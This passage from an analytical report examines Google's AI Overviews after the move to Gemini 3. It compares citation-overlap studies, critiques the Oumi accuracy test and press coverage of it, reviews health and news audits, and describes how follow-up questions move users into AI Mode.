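Two other comparisons suggest that the model does not by itself decide the sources, and that the search system around it matters a great deal. Grossman and colleagues put the same questions to Google's search engine and to Gemini 2.5 Flash connected to Google Search. Gemini's sources had a similarity of only 0.11 with those in the overviews, lower than the similarity between overviews and ordinary results, even though a Gemini model of the same generation wrote the overviews. One cause is that some large websites, such as Facebook and Yelp, block a Google crawler setting called Google-Extended, which keeps them out of Gemini's answers but is not supposed to affect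 overviews. SISTRIX found a similarity of 0.17 between the domains cited in AI Overviews and AI Mode, although both products ran on Gemini 3 for most of the period.

Gemini 3 probably increased the number of links per answer, since the rise was large, appeared in every subject and matches what Google announced. It may also have led the overviews to cite YouTube more often. The disappearance of 37,870 domains is poor evidence of any effect from the model.

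### Why estimates of overlap run from 17% to 76%

Website owners have worked for years to get into Google's top ten results, but published findings differ widely on whether a place there still earns a link in the overview.

Ahrefs, a search-data company, examined 863,000 search phrases and 4 million cited addresses in *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* (Linehan, 2026). About 38% of the cited pages also appeared in the first ten positions for the same search, 31% appeared in positions 11 to 100, and 31% did not appear in the first 100. In July 2025, Ahrefs had reported that about 76% appeared in the first ten. Linehan suggests that overviews now depend less on the original search and more on fan-out, the related searches Google runs to build an answer, perhaps because of Gemini 3.

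That first count included ads, video boxes and other blocks as positions. Counting only the standard links left the top-ten figure almost the same, at 37.1%, but raised the share outside the top 100 to 36.7%. Some cited pages evidently appear on the results page only inside one of these blocks.

Linehan also mentions that Ahrefs had improved its parser, the program that finds the links in an overview, to detect more of them. This could produce a large drop in overlap without any change at Google. For example, if an overview has twelve links and the parser detects only the four most prominent, three of which rank in the top ten, the overlap is 75%. If a better parser also finds the other eight, and two of those rank in the top ten, the overlap falls to 42%. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Citations From Top-Ranking Pages Drop Sharply* pointed out that the two Ahrefs figures are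 therefore not directly comparable, though its headline still reported a sharp drop.

BrightEdge, which sells similar software, published *AI Overviews at the One-Year Mark* on 12 February 2026 with a figure of about 17%. The monthly table behind that figure covers February to July 2025, when the values stayed between 16.1% and 16.9%. The table ends half a year before the switch to Gemini 3, so it can't show a fall after the switch, though some readers took the figure as a second sign of one.

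In July 2025, Ahrefs put the overlap at about 76% and BrightEdge put it at 16.6%. Their different methods produced a gap of about 60 percentage points for the same product, much more than the 38-point fall that Ahrefs later reported. A change in method could easily account for that entire fall.

BrightEdge's 17% figure agrees with its earlier report, *AI Overview Citations Now 54% from Organic Rankings*, which found that 16.7% of citations came from the top ten results. The 54% in that report includes cited pages that rank anywhere in the ordinary results. Search Engine Journal mistakenly compared the 17% with the 54%, as if the overlap had fallen sharply within months.

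SE Ranking found in February that 19% of the sources cited in overviews were top-ten pages, again with no figure from before the switch for comparison. This percentage also depends on how many links an overview has. Overviews averaged 15.22 sources, so 19% is about 2.9 pages. The same 2.9 pages would have been 25% of the 11.55 sources in early January. The percentage can therefore fall when Google adds links, even if no top-ten page loses its link. For a website that ranks well, the share of top-ten pages that get a link would be more useful, but most of these studies don't report it.

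The figures from Ahrefs and SE Ranking probably differ because of a similar unpublished detail. Ahrefs's four million addresses over 863,000 searches come to fewer than five per search, a third of SE Ranking's average. If Ahrefs mostly records the prominent links and these tend to rank better, its percentage will be higher.

Two academic studies found intermediate levels of overlap, one before the switch to Gemini 3 and one after. Grossman and colleagues collected results for 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025 and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 between the sources of overviews and the first page of ordinary results. Since each list had about nine entries, roughly 30% of the cited pages were also on the first page. Xu and colleagues gathered 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 and found 48.0% of cited domains in the top ten. They counted a match whenever the same website appeared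 in both places, even with different pages, which makes matches more likely than comparing individual pages.

| Source | When collected | What counts as a match | Cited sources also in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, earlier study | reported July 2025 | same page, older parser | about 76% |
| BrightEdge | February to July 2025 | cited source ranks | 16% to 17% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | same page, first page of results | about 30% (calculated) |
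| Deda | February 2026 | source in the side panel ranks | 19% |
| Linehan | reported March 2026 | same page, newer parser | 38% |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April 2026 | same website | 48.0% |

The figures show no trend over time. They differ partly because the studies used different searches. BrightEdge found an overlap of 24% in healthcare and 11% in finance, so a sample with more health questions would give a higher average. To tell whether the overlap changed on 27 January, a study would need to run the same searches with the same parser shortly before and after that date, and nobody has published one.

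The percentage of overlap between overview citations and ordinary results also depends on which set it is measured against. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) looked at medical questions and found that overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results, which is the more useful figure for a hospital that ranks third. The same 6,412 shared pages made up only 27% of everything the overviews cited, because the overviews had many more sources.

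Except in Ahrefs's 2025 study, most cited pages come from outside the top ten, and this was already true before Gemini 3. A high ranking makes a page more likely to be cited but doesn't guarantee it a link.

### What kinds of websites benefit

Overviews already favoured YouTube before Gemini 3. In Grossman and colleagues' December data, the share of queries for which YouTube appeared was 17 percentage points higher in overviews' sources than in ordinary results. Reddit's share was 28 points lower, and Wikipedia's and Facebook's were each about 12 points lower. Overviews also cited google.com more often than it appeared in ordinary results. Gemini 3 may have strengthened this existing preference for Google's own websites.

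Ahrefs found that YouTube accounted for 18.2% of the cited pages that didn't rank in the top 100, or 5.6% of all citations. Search Engine Journal gave the 5.6% as YouTube's total share, but it excludes YouTube pages that did rank in the top 100, so it doesn't contradict SE Ranking's figure of 10.74%.

In the December data, overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions. For questions about what a member of Congress is known for, they cited congress.gov far less often and large newspapers somewhat more. *Does the Citation Matter?* found a similar pattern in medicine, where overviews tended to cite commercial health publishers, while ordinary results tended to list government services and academic hospitals.

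Grossman and colleagues found that websites that blocked Google-Extended were less likely to appear in overviews, even though Google says that blocking it has no such effect. They accounted for each website's popularity and subject, but websites that block Google-Extended may differ in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that Google penalises them.

Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable view of the sources in spring 2026. They scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, using a published index that combines expert and public ratings. Cited websites averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for everything on the first page of results. Much of the difference comes from social media and video, which made up half of the links on those pages but only 14.2% of the links in overviews. However, the first three ordinary results, where most people look, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources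 (0.753 against 0.736).

Their searches came from Google's list of trending topics, and about half were about sport. That strongly affected which websites appeared. USA Today alone received 2.8% of the citations, a larger share than all 33 media outlets in SE Ranking's sample combined. A publisher that covers live events and one that writes buying guides could draw opposite but correct conclusions about their own traffic from these two studies.

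On 6 May 2026, Google announced changes to how it shows links in AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, presented as a way to help people find relevant websites. A later rise or fall in citations could therefore reflect where Google displays links as well as which pages it picks. Commercial data have a related problem, as *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) found that Ahrefs's and Semrush's counts of AI answers were not comparable even for the same group of pages.

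Pagadala used only Ahrefs's index to look at US answers from October 2026 that named or cited large companies in the eleven sectors of the S&P 500 share index. Video and community websites made up a median of 21% of the citations in AI Overviews and AI Mode, compared with 0.6% to 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's own chatbot, Gemini. The difference held in every sector, nine months after the switch and with several newer models in use.

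## Whether the answers became more accurate

Overviews written by Gemini 3 probably answered factual questions correctly a little more often than those written by the previous model, but the pages they linked to were less likely to support everything in the answer. Both findings come from one study by the AI company Oumi for The New York Times, and its strictest before-and-after comparison covers only 158 questions. The larger audits of 2026 covered only overviews from after the change.

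### How Oumi tested the overviews

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). For each question, two people had to arrive at the same answer independently. OpenAI also kept a question only if at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong, so the questions are obscure by design. Without a search engine, GPT-4o got 38% of them right.

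Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains the procedure, which Oumi ran in October 2025 and again in February 2026:

1. A program entered each question into Google through an automated browser, and retried several times if no overview appeared.
2. It expanded the overview, took a screenshot and saved the links. Other software turned the screenshot into text.
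3. The program opened the cited pages and copied the passages that the links pointed to.
4. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer and marked it correct or incorrect.
5. HallOumi++, an unreleased Oumi model, checked each claim in the overview against the cited material.
6. People checked a small sample of the verdicts.

Most questions dropped out at the third step. Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept an overview only if all its links did this and the program could find every passage. In February that left 1,609 overviews, or 37% of the questions. Press reports generally describe the study as covering 4,326 searches, which is the number of questions in SimpleQA, but the detailed results come only from the overviews Oumi kept.

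Oumi didn't publish the equivalent number for October. Only 158 questions were usable in both runs, which suggests October's total was much smaller. If questions had dropped out at random, October would have had about 425 usable overviews.

### Correct answers and supported answers

In October, 85% of overviews were correct, compared with 91% in February. Of the 1,609 February overviews, 630 (39%) were correct and had every claim supported by the cited sources. Another 842 (52%) were correct but contained at least one claim the cited sources did not support, which made them harder to check. The remaining 9% were wrong.

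An answer counts as "correct" if it gets the fact that the question asked for right, even if other details are wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. That overview would count as correct if the question asked only for his age at death.

An answer can also be false even when its source supports it. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post about winning an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google named Germain first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the championship, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article. An answer can also contradict its source. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record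 of it, but linked to the organisation's list, which includes Ma.

Oumi also counted 4,876 individual claims in the 1,609 overviews, about three each, and found that the sources supported 67% of them. Even when an overview's answer was wrong, the sources supported about half of its claims, so a few confirmed details are weak evidence that the main answer is right.

### The same 158 questions before and after

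The fairest comparison uses the questions for which Oumi could assess an overview in both runs.

| | October, old model | February, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| All correct answers | 89% | 94% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Accuracy on these questions was higher than the headline figure on both dates, so the questions were probably somewhat easier than the rest. The gain was nearly the same, at five points instead of six.

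With 158 questions, though, five points is only about eight answers. The standard error gives a sense of how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. For two independent samples of the same size n, with shares p₁ and p₂, it is:

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

The standard error for accuracy is about 3.1 percentage points, so the gain of 5 points is 1.6 standard errors. The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell by 14 points, or about 22 answers. The standard error for that share is 5.5 points, so the fall is about 2.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance, and only the fall in support meets that threshold.

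This calculation treats the two runs as if they had used different questions. A paired test would be better, because it compares each question with itself and counts only those whose result changed:

z = (improved − worsened) ÷ √(improved + worsened)

If eight answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, the test result would be 2.8, which is fairly strong evidence of a gain. If 17 improved and nine got worse, it would be 1.6. Those are roughly the two extremes, since only about 17 answers were wrong in October. Running the test requires question-by-question results, which Oumi hasn't published. The true figure is likely to be above 1.6, because a question that is hard in October is usually still hard in February. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

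Most press coverage misdescribed two numbers in the table. The Times reported that 37% of *correct* answers were "ungrounded" in October and 56% in February, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* and Search Engine Land repeated the error. In Oumi's diagram, these are shares of all 158 overviews, since 52% and 37% add up to the 89% that were correct. As shares of correct answers, they should be about 42% and 60%.

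The mistake makes little difference to the story, since the rise is 18 points instead of 19. The statement that more than half of correct answers in February were ungrounded also holds in the larger sample, where 842 of 1,472 correct overviews (57%) had an unsupported claim.

### Why support may have fallen

Webb notes that others have found more hallucination in models that reason before answering, and suggests that something similar may have happened here. That may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations.

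One possible explanation is that the overviews got longer. An overview counts as fully supported only if its sources support every claim, so overviews with more claims are less likely to qualify. If each claim has an independent 80% chance of being supported, 51% of overviews with three claims will be fully supported, compared with 41% of those with four. One more claim per overview could therefore produce most of the fall that Oumi measured, even if sources supported Gemini 3's claims as often as before. Oumi gave the number of claims for February but not for October.

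Oumi also could not know which text Google gives the model. It assumed that Gemini sees the linked passage, the page's title and its address, and it seems to have judged support on the same material. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of the page, or pages that Google never listed. A claim confirmed two paragraphs below the linked passage would then count as unsupported. Oumi's test therefore does not justify the Times's statement that the linked websites did not fully support the answers. If Google began picking passages differently in January, measured support could have fallen even if the pages backed the answers as well as before.

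Webb gives no exact dates, so the February run may also have overlapped with the fault that removed or replaced many overviews' sources. Oumi's filter would have excluded overviews with no links, but those with the wrong links could have stayed in.

Whatever the cause, someone reading the overview who taps a link and doesn't find the claim in the passage still has to search the rest of the page.

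### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the study had "serious holes" and did not reflect what people search for. In a longer statement, Google also complained that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark "known for being full of errors" (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*).

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, after asking a third person to answer 1,000 of them. Google researchers found more problems when they built a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). The original test had 119 near-identical questions about the founding of Colombian towns. When the researchers checked for conflicting sources, they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%. That share overstates the problem in the full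 test, because they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and those are more likely to have faulty reference answers.

Faulty questions could therefore explain a good part of the 9% of overviews that Oumi marked wrong. But they explain the change between October and February much less well, because Oumi used the same reference answers both times.

Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the original test and on Google's version are within about three points of each other. That small difference doesn't mean the faulty questions had little effect. Haas and colleagues show that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as they removed or corrected the faulty questions, then fell to 55.6% when they took out some of the easiest questions. The final score is close to the original 55.1% because the two steps roughly cancelled out.

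Haas and colleagues also found in Google's paper that models with access to tools such as search answered the cleaned questions almost perfectly, so they recommended the test only for models without such tools. AI Overviews always use search, so Oumi was mostly testing whether Google could find the right page and read it properly. The 91% score looks less impressive beside a near-perfect one, even allowing for the faulty questions.

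The Times also reported that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own analysis, and described this as similar to Oumi's result. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 28% is for the model on its own. Google replied that overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results, and Oumi's 9% error rate is consistent with that.

Webb cited the hand checks in support of using AI to grade AI. In a sample of 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This is a limited check, because 25 overviews contain only about 75 claims at three claims each. (Webb names the other judge as GPT-4 in this passage but as GPT-5 everywhere else, so "GPT-4" is probably a slip.)

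Independent evidence on HallOumi is less favourable. *Does the Citation Matter?*, a Northwestern University paper, compared the publicly available version with human coders on 100 statements. The coders judged 67% of the statements supported, and HallOumi accepted 54%. HallOumi++ is a later model and may be better. If it is also too strict, Oumi's figures for support are too low in both months, but the fall between them would remain unless HallOumi++ is stricter with Gemini 3's writing style.

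Google's complaint about the choice of questions is harder to answer. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "somewhat valid" in Ortiz's article, while defending outside tests that use the ordinary search page. SimpleQA has no requests for advice and no comparisons like the one between a smart ring and a smartwatch, because those have no single correct answer. It also has no recent news, because every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023 and have an answer that would never change. Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and Google answered in its overview that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared directly underneath. SimpleQA can't measure whether Gemini 3 makes fewer mistakes of this kind.

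### Errors per hour

The most widely repeated number from the Times article was that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation starts from Google's five trillion searches a year, about 571 million an hour, and applies Oumi's error rate to all of them. As Ortiz points out, many searches don't produce an overview. The total changes a great deal with the assumptions:

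| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 3% | 2.3 million |

TechSpot published the first of these totals. Chandler (2026) assumed the second in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, expressing it as 616 million a day. The 13.7% is the share of searches for which Xu and colleagues got an overview in March and April 2026, and the 3% is only an illustration.

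Even the third row isn't a proper estimate. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sport, and found overviews for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. More importantly, the 9% comes from questions that OpenAI selected because its models had trouble with them. The error rate could be much lower for ordinary searches, or higher for long or unusual questions. Nobody outside Google has the mix of searches needed to calculate the overall rate.

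The total would still leave out what people would have read otherwise. The Decoder notes that Oumi didn't test whether ordinary results would have served searchers better. In one of the Times's examples, the overview said Bob Marley's house became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. One page it cited, a Wikipedia article, gave both years, so a person who clicked on it might have got the same wrong answer.

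### Other tests in 2026

Xu and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the cited sources support the answers. It did not measure whether the answers are true. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to check them against the full text of the cited pages. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim, and for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the other 1.4%, the sources contradicted each other.

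The true rate might be as low as 5.3%, because the team could not read social media posts and videos that may have supported some of the claims. Some weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check.

Oumi found a third of claims unsupported and Xu and colleagues found a ninth, most likely in part because Xu and colleagues read whole pages. Yet 41.9% of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' data were fully supported, close to the 39% that Oumi found both correct and fully supported. Xu and colleagues' overviews averaged about 13 claims, compared with Oumi's three, so each had many more chances to include an unsupported claim. This is a good reason not to compare the share of fully supported overviews between studies, or between models that write at different lengths.

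Because the searches came from trending topics, this is also the closest thing to a test on news. In politics, 93.7% of claims were supported, which was above average. But data collection began in March, so there is no figure for the old model.

The main test on health is *Does the Citation Matter?*, for which the Northwestern team collected overviews on 16–18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors list what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews, which earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of the statements were false.

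Some of the errors were serious, however. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions contained such a claim. Overviews did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% of 413 cases included advice to seek care with appropriate urgency.

After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, the team estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements it could check, with a margin of about 12 points either way. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but they used only 74 overviews, and most of their searches were much shorter than the Northwestern questions, which averaged 44 words. The gap between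 these two tests of the same product is far larger than the 14-point fall in Oumi's comparison, so comparing a study from before January with a different study from after it would reveal almost nothing about the model. By September, a newer model than Gemini 3 may have been writing many of the overviews anyway.

Two further reports are more about harmful answers than the change of model. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) covers a test in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts. Common Sense Media reported inaccurate answers and poor handling of mental health crises across AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google disputed the findings. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents Australian research on searches for topics such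 as "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that has attracted conspiracy theories.

The Northwestern data help explain how answers in Oumi's results could become more accurate and less supported at the same time. Health overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the others (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness together, about the same as the 39.2% for those with sources. The Northwestern team suggests that Gemini may rely partly on what it learned in training, or that Google may find links to match an answer after the model has written it. If either is true, a model that learned more in training could get more answers right while its links support less of what it writes.

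## How a follow-up question moves into AI Mode

When someone asks a follow-up question from an AI Overview, Google answers it in AI Mode instead of on an ordinary results page. On phones, tapping "Show more" to read the rest of the overview also opens AI Mode's chat screen, so people can end up there without wanting a conversation. Google says people prefer this design but has not published the evidence.

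### From the overview to the second answer

On a phone, the hand-off has worked like this since January 2026:

1. Google shows a shortened overview at the top of the results page. The ordinary links are further down the same page.
2. The searcher taps "Show more", and a longer answer opens on a screen that covers the page. The links are still underneath, but out of sight.
3. The searcher types a question into the "Ask anything" bar, and Google passes it to AI Mode with context from the first search.
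4. AI Mode runs a new query fan-out and writes a new answer with its own links. There is normally no ranked list of results for this question.
5. The searcher asks something else or closes the screen, which brings back the results page for the first question.

The Keyword, a news site that shares its name with Google's blog, reported at the launch that standard links stay visible below the overviews. The links stay visible only until the searcher taps "Show more".

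Closing AI Mode brings back the results for the first question, so someone who wants ordinary results for the follow-up has to type it again in the normal search box. In the earlier sleep example, closing AI Mode after the heart-rate question brings back the product reviews, and the searcher has to enter that question again to see a ranked list of medical sites. A partial exception is that Google sometimes offers a set of web links when it lacks confidence in an AI answer, according to its help page for AI Mode.

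Moving into AI Mode can also leave two entries in the user's search history, one for the original query and one for the move. Deleting the conversation from the AI Mode history doesn't remove the original query from the general search history, so the user has to delete that separately. Google describes this for the older "Dive deeper in AI Mode" shortcut, but the newer route presumably works the same way.

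### What Google means by keeping the context

Google has described the context in slightly different ways. In January, Google wrote of keeping "the context from AI Overviews". On its help page, Google refers instead to context from the "original search". The difference could matter, because Google has not spelled out exactly what AI Mode receives. These are the main possibilities, with invented follow-ups:

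| What Google carries over | A follow-up that should then work |
|---|---|
| The first question only | "Which one has the longer battery life?" |
| The question and the overview's text | "Why did you call the second one less accurate?" |
| The question, the text and the cited pages | "How many people took part in the sleep test you linked to?" |

The second possibility seems most likely. Chatbots usually send the model the conversation so far with each new message, and the overview would naturally count as the first reply. AI Mode might still answer the third follow-up by searching for the test again.

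If the overview's text does carry over, so can its mistakes. Someone who read the overview that gave the wrong year for Bob Marley's museum, then asked what else happened in Jamaica that year, might get a list of events from the wrong year. AI Mode runs new searches, which could expose the error, but Google hasn't said whether AI Mode checks the overview before building on it. Researchers could test this by asking follow-up questions about overviews they know to be wrong.

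It is also not entirely clear whether "Show more" continues the same text or replaces it with a new answer. According to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview summaries now let you ask follow-up questions on mobile*, tapping it brings up the full overview with a text box, which suggests that Google keeps the text. But Schwartz wrote in *Google tests pushing searchers from AI Overviews with follow up questions* that the button in the December test would lead to a detailed AI answer instead of loading more sources. Search Engine Roundtable reported at the time of the unannounced October 2025 test that the tap skipped the rest of the overview and its row of citations.

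Google may have changed the design between the tests and the launch. Its help page calls the new screen a "detailed view" of the overview, which fits Android Authority's account better. Someone who taps the button partway through a paragraph presumably expects to see the rest of it.

The answer to the follow-up, by contrast, is new. AI Mode searches again and may use a different model, as it probably did for a while after May 2026. It also tends to cite different websites, since SISTRIX found little overlap between the domains cited in AI Overviews and AI Mode. A review site linked in the overview could therefore be missing from the next answer, even if the subject hardly changes. Google said in May that the links become more relevant as people explore further, which may be true, but the more relevant links will often lead to other websites.

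### Tapping "Show more" to finish reading

In the old design, reading on and starting a conversation were separate actions, and users could see from the "Dive deeper in AI Mode" label that the shortcut led to AI Mode.

According to Li, tapping "Show more" to finish reading an overview in the new design opens AI Mode, even before the user asks a follow-up question. Li's site, 9to5Google, described the December test the same way in *Google Search adding seamless transition from AI Overviews to AI Mode*, and Android Central's *Google now turns search on mobile into a conversation* also says the tap opens AI Mode automatically. Android Authority and Google's help page, however, say that AI Mode opens only when the user enters a question.

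These accounts probably describe the same screen. It looks like AI Mode, with the "Ask anything" bar at the bottom, but contains the longer overview. Whether a person reading it is "in AI Mode" therefore depends mostly on how the term is defined.

The definition can greatly change the count of people who enter AI Mode. Suppose 1,000 people see a shortened overview, 300 tap "Show more" and 30 type a question. By Li's description, 300 people have entered AI Mode, but by Google's, only 30 have. The other 270 wanted to read the rest of an answer, and some may have closed the screen as soon as they saw that the results were gone.

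Some evidence suggests that tapping the button is common. PPC Land (2026) reports that 88% of participants clicked "Show more" in a May 2025 study that followed 70 people through eight search tasks. The median participant scrolled through only 30% of the overview. PPC Land takes the 88% as a sign of substantial interest in deeper information, but the low scroll depth suggests that many people opened the longer answer and then read little of it.

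The 88% may also overstate how often people tap. If it means that 88% of participants tapped at least once in eight tasks, the rate per task could be much lower. With the same chance p of a tap in every task:

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.88, so p ≈ 0.23

If that reading is right, people expanded about one overview in four. People may also read more carefully in a study than they do at home, and the study predates the new design.

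Google may have moved the entrance to AI Mode because most people don't scroll far enough to reach a shortcut at the end of the expanded overview. Android Central says the new bar slides into view at the bottom of the screen, where people can see it without reading to the end.

### From a phone test to the homepage

Stein announced the phone test in December 2025, in a post that Search Engine Roundtable quoted at length. He said the aim was that people "shouldn't have to think about where or how to ask" a question. 9to5Google could not yet see the new design on its own accounts. Google launched it on phones eight weeks after the announcement.

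A desktop version appeared in April 2026, when the search specialist Brodie Clark clicked "Show more" and got a view much like AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Testing Jumping To AI Mode Directly From AIOs ON DESKTOP* (2026) noted that people could still scroll down to the full search results. This made the change milder than the one on phones.

Google launched the follow-up link on desktops on 19 May, at its annual developer conference, Google I/O. *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (Google, 2026) described AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of "one, seamless AI Search experience". In that description, users still started with a question and a results page, and reached AI Mode only when they asked a follow-up.

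On the same day, Google began introducing a new search box that grows as people type, suggests ways to phrase a question and accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs. 9to5Google reported that one of the shortcuts beneath it led to AI Mode. People could therefore enter AI Mode before seeing an overview. The box also encourages longer questions, the kind Google had built AI Mode to answer.

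Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reported that in late August Google began expanding some overviews without a tap, with the "Ask anything" box already open. The headline slightly overstates the change, because the searcher stays on the results page and AI Mode starts only with a follow-up question. But the ordinary links moved much further down. Google cancels the expansion if the searcher has already started scrolling, so they don't lose their place.

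Android Authority's *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026) found that this happened on desktops whenever its reporter asked for a definition. The overview often filled the browser window. On phones, the same searches still produced a short overview and a button.

| Design | What opens the longer answer | Where the ordinary results are |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2026 | "Show more" | Below the expanded overview |
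| Phones since January | "Show more" | Behind a new screen |
| Desktop test in April | "Show more" | Further down, within reach by scrolling |
| Some desktop searches since August | Nothing, it expands by itself | Further down the same page |

Definitions are a strange place to start, because Google said in January that the follow-up link was for people with complex questions and that a simple result was enough for quick facts. Someone who looks up "algorithmic", the word in the first example that circulated, probably wants a quick fact. A Google spokesperson said that overviews expand where its systems determine that this is most useful, but did not explain how they determine it.

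The latest change lets people skip the overview completely. In late November, Google altered the AI Mode button on its homepage so that clicking it switches between ordinary search and AI Mode, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*. A new sidebar also lets people resume earlier AI Mode conversations, as reported in TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026). People can now ask a follow-up question days after the first one without going through a results page.

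Google seems to be planning a much larger change for 2027. *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* (Schwartz, 2026), published on 30 November, summarises a Business Insider report on an internal document that Reid shared with some employees in October. The document describes a "personal knowledge agent" that would know users' interests, favourite creators and subscriptions, and eventually act for them. Google declined to comment.

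The planned agent would use far more context than the follow-up link, which uses one earlier search. It would draw on information from much of a person's life, building on Personal Intelligence, which already lets AI Mode use a person's Gmail and Photos if they agree. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’*, adds that Google wants Search to keep people up to date without any work on their part, including on topics nobody has written about. A conversation might then start without a question.

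These accounts describe the information and abilities Google wants Search to have, but they don't establish whether Search will keep a separate overview, a "Show more" button or a list of links. Internal plans also change, so the document is weak evidence of what the page will look like in a year.

### Do people prefer the new design?

Google's only public justification for the launch was one sentence from Stein about what people had preferred in testing. Stein didn't give a sample size, explain how Google measured preference, or describe the design it compared with the new one. "Testing" could mean a survey, a laboratory study of a few dozen people, or a live experiment on millions of searches.

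The biggest problem is probably the missing comparison with the old design's shortcut at the end of the expanded overview. TechRadar's *Google Search gets smarter AI Overviews with Gemini 3* explained that people previously had to open the AI Mode tab and start the search again. Almost anyone would rather not retype a question, but the new design has a much smaller advantage over the shortcut.

Stein's stated aim also makes people's behaviour harder to interpret. If people don't have to think about where to ask, many will use whatever is in front of them, so their use of it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

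Google made a similar claim about the overviews that expand automatically. Its spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that, according to Google's research, users find Search more helpful this way and "engage deeper in follow-up exploration". The research might be good evidence of helpfulness if Google published it. But more follow-up is what one would expect from showing more people an open text box, whether or not they like it.

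The cancelled expansions could also distort the result, because people who scroll straight to the links never see the expanded overview. If Google compared those who saw it with everyone else, it would have left many of the people least interested in AI answers out of the first group. The fair comparison is between everyone assigned the new design and everyone assigned the old one, whatever they then did. Google may well have done this, but it hasn't said so.

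Google made an older claim with a related weakness when it brought overviews to six more countries, including the United Kingdom and India. *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* says that people who use the feature search more and are more satisfied. The overviews may not be the cause, because people who already like Google are probably more inclined to use its new features.

A proper test would have to separate preference from convenience. Google could assign people at random to three designs:

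- the old one, in which "Show more" expands the overview in place and the AI Mode shortcut is at the end
- a middle one, in which the overview still expands in place but an "Ask anything" bar stays on the screen
- the new one, in which the longer answer covers the results

The difference between the first two designs would show how much people gain from an easier way to ask a question. The difference between the last two would show whether they also like having the results covered. If people were as happy with the second design as with the third, Google could offer follow-up questions without hiding the links.

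A more visible box will attract more follow-up questions, so counting them wouldn't be enough. Google would also need to ask people whether they had found what they wanted, and record how many closed the new screen within a few seconds or repeated the search. It would have to separate simple factual questions from complicated ones and keep measuring for some weeks, since people may try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest.

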